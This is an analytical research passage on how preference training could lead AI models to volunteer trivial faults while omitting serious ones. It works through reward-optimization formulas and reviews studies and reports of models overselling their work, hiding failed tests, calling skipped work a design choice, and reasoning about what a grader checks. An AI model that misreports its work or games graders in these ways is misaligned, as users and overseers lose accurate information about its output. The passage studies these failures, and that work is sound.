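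That scale was designed for limitations that models find in other people's papers, where the grader can consult the paper. A grader who reads a self-report without opening the files can see that a naming slip is unimportant, but not that the report omits something worse. The examples don't show how often developers use either kind of criterion in training, or how strictly AI graders apply it to trivial admissions.

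### The sign of the reward by type of admission

An admission has a positive sign if adding it to an output raises the output's score, and a negative sign if adding it lowers the score. Researchers have directly measured the sign of only one of the four types of admission below.

| Type of admission | Example from the refund task | Sign of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the central answer | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think refunds work." | Measured: negative on average |
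| Peripheral fault | "One variable name is inconsistent." | Unknown |
| Generic caveat | "Further testing may be useful." | Unknown |
| Major fault | "The test never runs the new function." | Unknown, probably negative if the grader would otherwise miss the fault |

A model has to check its work to find an inconsistent variable name, but it can add a generic caveat, such as a recommendation for further testing, after any task. If a grader gives even slight credit for such a caveat, the model could learn to add one to every report. These caveats are worded much like the hedges that Fein and colleagues tested, which suggests that graders would penalize them. But the penalty may not apply to a caveat at the end of a report, because it does not weaken any particular claim.

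The table's estimate for major faults rests on two inferences. First, reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and an admission that the test is useless gives the grader a much stronger reason to doubt the work. Second, the grader may have no other way of learning about the fault. If it opens the test file and finds the problem itself, the admission might even raise the score, because the work has already lost its points and only the report's honesty is left to judge. None of the experiments on AI graders compared cases where the grader found the fault itself with cases where it learned of the fault only from the admission.

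The missing measurement for peripheral faults would be easy to make, since anyone can download several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues used. A researcher could take a few hundred coding reports with known major faults and write four versions of each: one that admits nothing, one that admits a naming slip, one that admits the major fault, and one that admits both. A fifth version should contain a neutral sentence as long as the admission of the naming slip, because length alone can change the score. When Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to mathematics questions, the older DeBERTa model's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 83.7%, while the AllenAI model's fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

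The researcher would also need several graders, and more than one version of each. In Guo's main sample, Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% of papers on the accept side, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, put only 12% there. If versions can differ that much in their overall verdicts on the same papers, they could easily differ too in whether a small admission raises or lowers the score.

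## How training turns a small rating advantage into a selective habit

A small admission probably changes a grader's score little, if at all. But training can turn a slight difference in score into a large difference in behavior, and a standard formula gives the size of the change.

### The optimum of penalized training

In symbols, the optimization step searches for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity, reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy, as large as possible:

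$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an output, $r(x,y)$ is its score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it was when this training started. The first term is the average score of the outputs that $\pi$ generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the outputs that $\pi$ generates, of the logarithm of $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the new probability of an output divided by its old one. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference policy to raise its average score.

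At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. This requires $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ to be the same for every output, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an output is therefore its old probability times an exponential function of its score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every output to a given prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in full in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, a method that aims at the same optimum. The formula is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and to statistical physics, where it describes the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and adds that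 language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

When one output's probability is divided by another's, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this probability ratio grows exponentially with the gap between the two outputs' scores. If the scores are equal, the ratio is the same as under the reference policy, however small $\beta$ is.

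The same arithmetic applies to a behavior. Suppose reports that flag a certain fault score $\Delta$ higher than otherwise identical reports that don't. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of flagging (the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging) by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. This is exact if flagging is unrelated to everything else that affects the score.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, $e^{\Delta}$ is also the odds that graders prefer the report that flags the fault. So the optimum multiplies the model's original odds of flagging the fault by the graders' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, which makes the exponent 10. If graders prefer the report that flags the fault 53.7% of the time, their odds are about 1.16 to 1, a preference too small to notice by reading through the comparisons. Raised to the tenth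 power, those odds become about 4.5, so a model that used to flag the fault in 20% of its reports would flag it in 53%. A 60% preference would raise that to about 94%.

### When flagging a fault pays

A simple model shows how one reward rule could push the flagging of minor and major faults in opposite directions. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented apart from $\beta$. Four quantities determine the score, in the same units as the reward:

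- $c$ is the cost of a fault, meaning the reward that the output loses if the grader learns of the fault without the model's help.
- $q$ is the chance that the grader finds the fault alone.
- $g$ is the credibility gain from volunteering a fault.
- $f$ is the share of the cost that remains after a voluntary admission. It is below 1 if graders treat an admitted fault as less damaging, as mock jurors did with admitted evidence.

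A flagged fault earns $g - fc$. An unflagged fault earns $-qc$ on average, because the grader finds it only some of the time. The advantage of flagging is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = g - (f - q)\,c$$

Suppose $g = 0.2$, $f = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy flags each of the two faults in the refund example 20% of the time.

| | Minor fault | Major fault |
|---|---|---|
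| Cost, $c$ | 0.1 | 2 |
| Chance that the grader finds it alone, $q$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward if flagged | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| Average reward if unflagged | −0.01 | −0.80 |
| Advantage of flagging, $\Delta$ | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Odds of flagging multiply by | 4.48 | 0.135 |
| Rate of flagging before training | 20% | 20% |
| Rate of flagging at the optimum | 53% | 3.3% |

The grader applies the same $g$ and $f$ to both faults and is more likely to find the major one. Training still makes the model mention the minor fault (the variable name) more often and the major one (the test) much less often. This happens because admitting either fault adds the same credibility, while the penalty for a known fault grows with its severity.

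Flagging a fault raises the expected rating when $q > f - g/c$. For the major fault, the right-hand side is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so admitting the useless test raises the expected rating only if the grader would otherwise find it more than half the time. For the minor fault, the right-hand side is negative, so admitting the naming slip raises the expected rating even if the grader would never find it. This is the condition from the discussion of exposure, $A > (1-q)S + qE$, with the rating for a hidden fault set to zero.

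The threshold depends heavily on $f$. If an admission did nothing to reduce the penalty ($f = 1$), the grader would have to find the useless test more than 90% of the time for the model to gain by admitting it. At $f = 0.5$ the threshold is exactly 0.4, so with $q = 0.4$ the model would gain only if an admission removed more than half the penalty.

The credibility gain $g$ matters most for minor faults. With the numbers in the table, $g$ has to exceed 0.05 for the remark about the variable name to raise the rating. Reward models score expressions of doubt lower, and if they did the same to admissions of small faults, $g$ could be negative. At $g = -0.05$, the model would flag the minor fault about 8% of the time, down from 20%. Training would then discourage admitting faults of any size, which would produce ordinary omission rather than a thunder-stealing habit.

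The size of the shift also depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ in their summarization experiments. At that setting, the same advantages would only raise the rate of flagging the minor fault from 20% to 25% and lower the rate for the major fault from 20% to 14%. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless you also know the scale of the reward.

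### How a small admission could shield a large omission

So far the two faults are independent. A model could learn to mention naming slips and omit bad tests because each behavior raises its ratings, without the admission making the omission harder to notice. In a limited hangout, the partial admission also stops people from looking further.

In the model, this means mentioning the variable name lowers the chance that the grader finds the useless test. A grader might check less because the author seems careful, or because of the crowding-out that Ye and colleagues suspect in AI reviewers. Suppose the remark lowers this chance, $q$, from 0.4 to 0.3. The expected penalty for hiding the test falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so hiding it gains another 0.2.

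A report can mention neither fault, either one, or both. The next table assumes that the reference policy mentions each fault independently of the other and each admission adds its own credibility gain.

| Report mentions | Before training | Optimum, if the remark leaves $q$ at 0.4 | Optimum, if the remark lowers $q$ to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 64% | 45.6% | 10.7% |
| Only the variable name | 16% | 51.1% | 88.5% |
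| Only the useless test | 16% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Both faults | 4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

A fall of ten percentage points in the chance of detection raises the selective report's share from about half of all reports to almost nine tenths. It also links the two admissions. Before training, a report that mentions the variable name is as likely as any other to mention the test. At the optimum with the lower $q$, 0.5% of the reports that mention the variable name also mention the test, compared with 3.3% of those that leave the name out. A user who knew this would trust a report slightly less after reading about the naming slip.

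Small admissions could displace large ones even if they did not affect what the grader finds. A grader who already thinks a report is candid because it admits the variable name might give no further credit for a second admission. Admitting the test would then bring its full penalty and no gain, so its disadvantage would double from 0.2 to 0.4, and the threshold for $q$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

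A remark about one flaw could also have the opposite effect, because it may make a grader look for more. In the model, the remark about the variable name adds 0.15 to the expected rating, and each extra percentage point in the chance of finding the test subtracts 0.02. If the remark raised that chance from 40% to above 47.5%, it would no longer improve the expected rating of a report that hides the test. Above 50%, admitting the test would improve the expected rating as well. Whether small admissions reassure graders or alert them therefore matters more than the size of the credibility gain, but no published experiment seems to have tested this.

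### The amplification result for sycophancy

Real reports differ in many ways at once, so the advantage of flagging a fault isn't a single number. The main theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) doesn't require it to be. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is preference optimization with a reward model, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. The theorem applies to any bounded feature of an output, not only agreement with the user.

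For the refund example, let $s(x,y)$ equal 1 if a report mentions the variable name and leaves out the test, and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for what is here $1/\beta$), the theorem gives the change in the share of such reports as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(s(x,y),\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

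The left side is the share after training minus the share before it. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. It is calculated over reports from the reference policy, so in principle a developer could predict the direction of the change before training by sampling such reports and scoring them.

If $p$ is the share of selective reports before training, the change can also be written as

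$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among selective reports and $m_0$ is its average among the others. Selective reports become more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost always or almost never writes such reports.

When optimization is weak, selective reports become more common if they score higher on average than the rest. Strong optimization can reverse this, because the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible with a counterexample that can be adapted to selective reports. Suppose every selective report scores 1. Of the other reports, 99 in 100 score 0, and one in 100 describes its faults so well that it scores 2. The averages are 1 and 0.02, so weak optimization makes selective reports more common.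 When optimization is strong enough that $\beta$ falls below about 0.22, the rare excellent reports outweigh the selective ones, which become less common. The average score of an admission is therefore not enough to predict the effect of heavy training.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the graders' choices between reports with the pattern and reports without it. If those choices fit the Bradley–Terry assumption, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that graders choose the report with the pattern.

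Reports that admit a small fault can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine tenths of these reports beat reports without an admission 60% of the time. In the remaining tenth, the admission leads graders to open the test file, and those reports win only 2% of the time. Reports with an admission then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower. A developer who counted wins would conclude that graders reward small admissions, but weak optimization would make them rarer.

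These results describe an ideal case. The covariance formula assumes training reaches the exact optimum and the policy can take any form. Inferring rewards from graders' choices assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores. When the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry assumption, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a reward gap only if the graders' bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

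They also ran experiments on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The model received different instructions for the two sets, which may have changed their style as well as their content. Since reward models give hedged responses lower scores, some of the gap could come from more assertive wording rather than from agreement.

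Next, they had a separate model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common among the kept responses on prompts where it had the higher average score, and less common on the other prompts. This pattern is partly almost inevitable, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. But the reward gap did carry over to responses that a different model wrote without instructions to agree or disagree.

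The theorem applies to selective admissions as well as to sycophantic agreement, but the measured reward gap applies only to the latter. The reward favored sycophancy on only a minority of prompts. The share for reports that mention a small fault and omit a large one could be higher or close to zero.

### Belief and intent in the formula

The optimum depends on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$. None of these is a belief about the user or an aim to mislead. In the flagging model, $q$ is a property of the grader, and the assistant does not have to estimate it. Training makes outputs that graders score higher more likely, whatever process inside the model produced them.

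For the same reason, the formula can't show that intent is absent. Suppose some of the reference policy's selective reports come from failing to notice that the test is useless, and others from reasoning about how to keep the user from rejecting the work. If the grader reads only the report, both kinds get the same score. By the ratio that GX-Chen and colleagues discuss, both then become more common by the same factor, so the proportion of each stays the same. A real network might behave differently, because what it learns on one prompt also affects its behavior on others, and one of the two processes could spread more easily.

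To admit small faults and omit large ones on tasks it has never seen, a model needs a cue that tracks how serious a fault is and so separates naming slips from useless tests. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately, as if a model could learn the best report for every task in isolation. The cue could be a good assessment of the damage, or it could be superficial. Remarks about names, formatting and comments have a recognizable vocabulary, so a model could learn to make such remarks and avoid sentences containing "does not run" without assessing any damage.

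### Where the pattern would come from

Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, an output with no chance of appearing before training has none afterward. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about bias, which optimization can amplify but does not create. If the reference policy flagged minor faults in one report out of 10,000, an advantage of 0.15 at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise this only to about four or five in 10,000. In practice, a rare pattern is even harder to reinforce, because a model learns from outputs that it or another model actually writes, and a pattern that never appears in them earns no reward.

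A model could learn the pattern from human writing, which includes the trivial limitations that Al Azher and colleagues describe in research papers. Millions of papers, product pages and status updates presumably contain many perfunctory admissions, and a model trained on them may produce similar ones before any grader has scored its work. If graders were then indifferent to such admissions, preference optimization would leave the habit unchanged. The flagging model's 20% starting rate represents this learned habit, but it is a guess, and a real reference policy may not flag minor and major faults equally often.

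Familiar wording might also earn a little extra reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which annotators tended to favor responses that were already likely under a base model, even among responses matched for correctness. A stock sentence about a minor limitation is very typical text, so this bias could add to $\Delta$ even if readers drew no conclusion about the author's honesty. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, because it is part of the grader preferences that a larger data set estimates more accurately.

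Nobody has measured $g$, $f$ or $q$ for reports on code, and $c$ depends on the task. The advantage $\Delta$ may be easier to recover than its parts. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to calculate the reward from the two policies, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. If training reached the optimum, $\Delta$ is therefore $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of flagging from before to after training. At $\beta = 0.1$, a rise in flagging from 20% to 53% would imply an advantage of 0.15.

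### Training that stops early or goes too far

Developers often stop training well before the optimum. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), when outputs are sorted into two classes, the penalty pulls the log-odds of a class back toward their reference value at a rate proportional to how far they have moved. If the reward pushes the log-odds at a steady rate of $\Delta$, they move fastest at the start, and the push and pull balance at the optimum, after a move of $\Delta/\beta$. Halfway there, the model in the refund example would flag the minor fault 35% of the time and the major fault 8% of the time. A model whose training ended early could therefore show a weaker form of the habit.

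Training can also make outputs less varied than the formula implies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates pressure toward a single best outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reason why a small $\beta$ is risky. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and among the policies it can represent, those that most often produce acceptable outputs tend to concentrate on a few of them. This argument concerns rewards that only mark outputs as valid or invalid, and its prediction is qualitative.

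A collapse of this kind would probably turn admissions into stock phrases. A model might add the same remark about inconsistent naming to report after report, whether or not the names in the code were inconsistent.

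## What trained models disclose and leave out

If graders can't see the faults in a model's work, training on their approval should make the work look better without making it less faulty. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Their models are small by current standards, and other researchers have since found serious problems with part of the experiment. But Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, which people who only see the finished models can't do.

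### Wrong answers that people approved

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

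Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models in separate runs. One predicted people's ratings of arguments about such passages. The other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' outputs. The second task had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

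| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs than the untrained model's, spending 558 seconds rather than 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

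Researchers who later examined the code found that missing context had shaped the question-answering result. During training, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, which was too little to settle the question in about 87% of cases, but it could still learn to argue well.

The same researchers repeated the run with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; guessing would give 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

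They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. They noted that the programming setup had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that result. Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

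That reply matters for the refund example, because a rater who never opens the test file is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the passage. Training with such a reward model can produce persuasive wrong answers, as in the original run, and the corrected run shows that supplying the passage can change the outcome a lot. But the run with the newer model and cut passages suggests that withholding information from the grader doesn't always lead to persuasive wrong answers.

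Neither task asked a model to report its own faults, so the experiment supports only one part of the habit explanation, that training can reward a model when its faults go unnoticed. It provides no evidence about whether graders reward small admissions.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen's team trained. You would expect this result if their model had no internal plan to mislead anyone, but also if the detector was measuring the wrong thing.

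### Large omissions behind small caveats

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his own experience with more recent models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that they often oversell their work, play down problems or fail to mention them, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

One of his cases closely resembles the refund example. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added none of the interruption points and did no testing of its own. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code.

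The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether the model had done the conversion, it answered that it had not. The model therefore recognized the missing conversion as a fault, at least once he asked.

The remark about backward compatibility, though, describes the major fault itself and makes it sound like a design choice, which is different from admitting a small fault and omitting a large one. Greenblatt saw something similar in limitations sections, which sometimes mentioned unfinished work without making clear that the model had simply skipped part of the task. In the refund example, the assistant could write that "the test uses a stand-in for the refund function." This states the relevant fact accurately, but many users wouldn't realize from it that the test is worthless.

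A thunder-stealing habit, by contrast, involves two separate faults. The difference affects measurement, because a researcher who only checks whether a report mentions the stand-in would count the major fault as disclosed. The two patterns might still have the same cause, if graders reward a candid tone and punish only the faults they understand to be serious.

Greenblatt also observed that when an AI reviewer pointed out that part of the work was missing, the model often described this as a documented limitation or something for future work, and the reviewer often accepted the answer. This is close to Marchetti's limited hangout, in which the admission comes after the cover story has failed. Greenblatt's observation shows that an AI reviewer that has already found a problem can accept it once it is called a limitation, but a reviewer that hasn't found the problem might respond differently.

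Most of his other cases contain a large omission and no small admission at all:

- A model ran a script to set up new machines. The script reported errors, and the model said that the task was done.
- A model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the intermediate answers. Asked to show some of the data, it presented a neat sample and mentioned no problem.
- A model merged several solutions to a task and described how they differed, without clearly flagging that one of them cheated.

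In each case, the model readily acknowledged the problem when he asked. He also writes that he virtually never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a bad job. This counts against the habit explanation, because a model that asserts success is overselling its work, not using small faults to look candid. But doubting the whole job is different from remarking on a variable name, and he didn't count how often models did either.

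His experience can't show how common any of this is. He often gave models long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, and he expects fewer problems when people work closely with a model on ordinary software. He is also unsure how many of the failures come from limited ability.

Greenblatt's guess fits the habit explanation fairly well. He suspects that training on hard-to-grade tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mostly to learned heuristics and motivated reasoning, not to a deliberate plan.

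Readers disagreed with him. One replied that he was underselling the problem, since a model trying as hard as it can to do what training would have rewarded would behave in just this way. Another was more worried about ability, because even models that seem well aligned might produce solutions to hard problems that only look good, to people and to the models themselves. The cases fit all of these views, since nobody could compare these models with versions of them trained on different rewards.

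### Tests of disclosure

Developers have begun to measure omissions like these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, describes a test of how the model summarizes flawed work. Anthropic gave the model records of coding sessions that had partly failed. In some, tests did not pass or a requested feature was missing, and in others the agent had made a design decision without the user's approval. A final message asked the model to summarize what it had done, without asking whether anything had gone wrong. Sometimes the message was neutral, and sometimes it included praise ("Looks like you did a great job!").

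Opus 4.8 failed to raise the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. These figures imply about a 7.5-fold reduction, though Anthropic calls it fivefold. Opus 4.7 did almost as badly as Mythos Preview.

A second test used data with a few broken entries. Anthropic either gave the model a small program that mishandled them, for example by counting failed measurements as zero, or asked it to write a program itself. To do well, the model had to notice the problem and fix it before reporting a result. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model with a perfect score.

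When earlier models failed this test, they had most often noticed that the method was questionable and reported the number anyway, so ignorance can't explain those omissions. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Anthropic suggests that a model might not mention a problem it has noticed because it is focused too narrowly on its task or because dealing with the problem would be inconvenient. Neither reason requires the model to want the user to believe anything false.

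The improvement shows that training on approval does not always lead a model to hide major faults. Anthropic pays workers to choose between outputs to help improve its models, yet Opus 4.8 disclosed the important failures about 96% of the time. We can't tell from this result what an older model like Opus 4.5 had learned from its graders, or which change in training fixed the problem.

The 3.7% figure is also probably too low for long, difficult projects. Anthropic describes its tests as relatively simple and short, and says models are most likely to leave things out in longer work. Anthropic also supplied the earlier steps in the coding sessions, so the model had not made the mistakes itself. It might be more candid about mistakes it did not make, or worse at spotting them.

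Greenblatt raised a more general objection before Opus 4.8 came out. The system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had also led him to expect well-behaved models, but he found them much worse in use. Problems were most common on tasks near the limit of what a model could do. If so, a fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, and scores can rise even if models still leave out just as much on the hardest work they can manage. Still, he thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year.

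Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, published on *LessWrong*, argues that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model knew it was being tested. A grader with the same blind spots as the model would miss the same faults. Anthropic checked for favoritism and found that Opus 4.8 scored transcripts no more generously when told that Claude had written them, but this check would not reveal shared blind spots.

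The low rate may have carried over to at least one later model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic measured a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic used the same test for both cards, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties," but that statement is too broad to rule out a change in disclosure in either direction.

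### Reasoning about graders during training

Anthropic also found that early versions of Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about a grader that nobody had mentioned. When asked to add a post to a business's social media schedule, one version listed what "the grader probably checks" and compared its draft with the list. Another user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock was set to an earlier date, and didn't ask the user about the discrepancy.

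Anthropic writes that these versions seemed to put the appearance of success ahead of actual success. It saw no clear examples of such reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than previous Claude models.

In a test of dangerous biological capabilities, a separate version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training also reasoned about a grader. The task had two conflicting goals, and the model decided to favor the one that was easier to check, because it expected the grader to mark an error there as wrong and doubted that the grader could verify the other. The same incentive would lead a model to leave out a fault it expected the grader to miss. But the model was choosing how to do the task rather than what to admit afterward, and this was one transcript out of 780.

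### When models describe themselves

A model might also understate its faults when someone asks about its behavior in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine language models behaved on nine sets of tests for behaviors such as giving in to a user's mistaken pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. They ran three of the models with and without extended reasoning. They then described the situations to each model and asked how often it would behave in a given way, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would.

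On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be, on average, 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The gap shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact test questions. On a test of ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves than for agents in general, so they weren't being cautious about every number. They also underestimated their actual rates of harmful behavior.

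Whether a model gave any useful answer sometimes depended on how the question was worded. PropensityBench tests whether models misuse tools under pressure. When asked about itself, nearly every model denied that it would. When asked about AI agents in general, the models gave more varied answers that better matched their measured behavior. They apparently had some relevant knowledge that they didn't apply to themselves.

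That knowledge was not really self-knowledge, though. When a model was given only a description of the situation, its answers about itself barely tracked where it would misbehave more or less (a correlation of 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when it was given the exact questions, but answers about agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. A user therefore learns little by asking an assistant whether it tends to hide serious problems. The user can learn more by asking whether a particular test runs the new function, because the assistant can check the file.

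The favorable bias is consistent with a model that has learned to look good, but it isn't evidence of a habit of admitting small faults and omitting large ones. The models were predicting their behavior, not reporting on finished work, and the comparison didn't separate small faults from large ones. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the results and treat it as descriptive. They could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

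### Minor and major faults in the same report

None of these tests compares how often a model discloses minor and major faults in the same output. Anthropic's summary test comes closest, but it measures only how often the model fails to raise important problems. A report that mentions a naming slip but not a failed test would presumably count the same as one that mentions neither.

Two models could therefore get the same score but behave quite differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each writes 100 reports on flawed work and leaves out the major fault in 28.

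| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that leave out the major fault | 28 | 28 |
| Of these, reports that mention a minor fault | 7 (25%) | 21 (75%) |
| Reports that disclose the major fault | 72 | 72 |
| Of these, reports that mention a minor fault | 18 (25%) | 18 (25%) |

Model A mentions minor faults equally often whether or not it discloses the major one, so its user can't infer from a small admission whether the major fault has been left out. Model B omits the major fault from more than half of the reports that mention a minor one, compared with about one in nine of its other reports, so a small admission from Model B is a warning sign. Both models omit the major fault 28% of the time, so a developer who measured only that rate would not see this difference.

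Even Model B's pattern would not show that graders taught it, because the model could have learned it from human writing. To find out, a researcher would have to plant a small fault and a large one in the same piece of work and compare the model's reports before and after preference optimization. The researcher would also have to score a report that the test uses a stand-in differently from a report that the test never runs the new function.

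## Whether the habit counts as deception

Suppose training on approval made a model behave like Model B. Its reports contain no false sentences, so it doesn't lie, but lying is only one way to deceive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives examples of deception without lying, such as a feint in sports and a speaker who leaves out information without saying anything false.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reviews the dispute and cites Chisholm and Feehan, whose 1977 account of deception includes cases where one person lets another go on believing something false. In the refund example, the user probably assumes from the start that a passing test checks something, and the assistant says nothing to correct that belief.

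### Definitions that require intent

To decide whether a program has deceptive intent, you need a way of telling what it aims at. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use conditions that Ward and others had worked out earlier. An agent deceives a listener about a claim if:

1. the agent intentionally causes the listener's decision;
2. the listener believes the claim, and the claim is false;
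3. the agent does not believe the claim.

Belief and intention are both defined here by behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. It intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In their example, an army that may be strong or weak either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees the army's choice but not its strength, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy stays away and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Since nine armies in ten are strong, an enemy that sees a defense assumes the army is strong and stays away. A weak army therefore gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because retreat brings an attack. If the enemy were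 certain to stay away, retreating would earn 3 points and the weak army would retreat. So it defends to keep the enemy away, and it succeeds because the enemy wrongly believes it is strong.

An assistant with a useless test is in the same position as the weak army. We can check whether it intends the user to accept the work by asking what it would write if the user were going to accept the work regardless of the report. If it would then mention the test, it was keeping quiet to get the work accepted. If it would write the same report, acceptance was not its reason, and the omission is not deception by this definition, even if it badly misleads the user.

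The first condition concerns the user's decision rather than their belief, so an assistant that aimed for acceptance without representing what the user thinks could still meet all three conditions. It would not intend to deceive in the narrower sense, because it would neither aim at the false belief nor choose it as a means.

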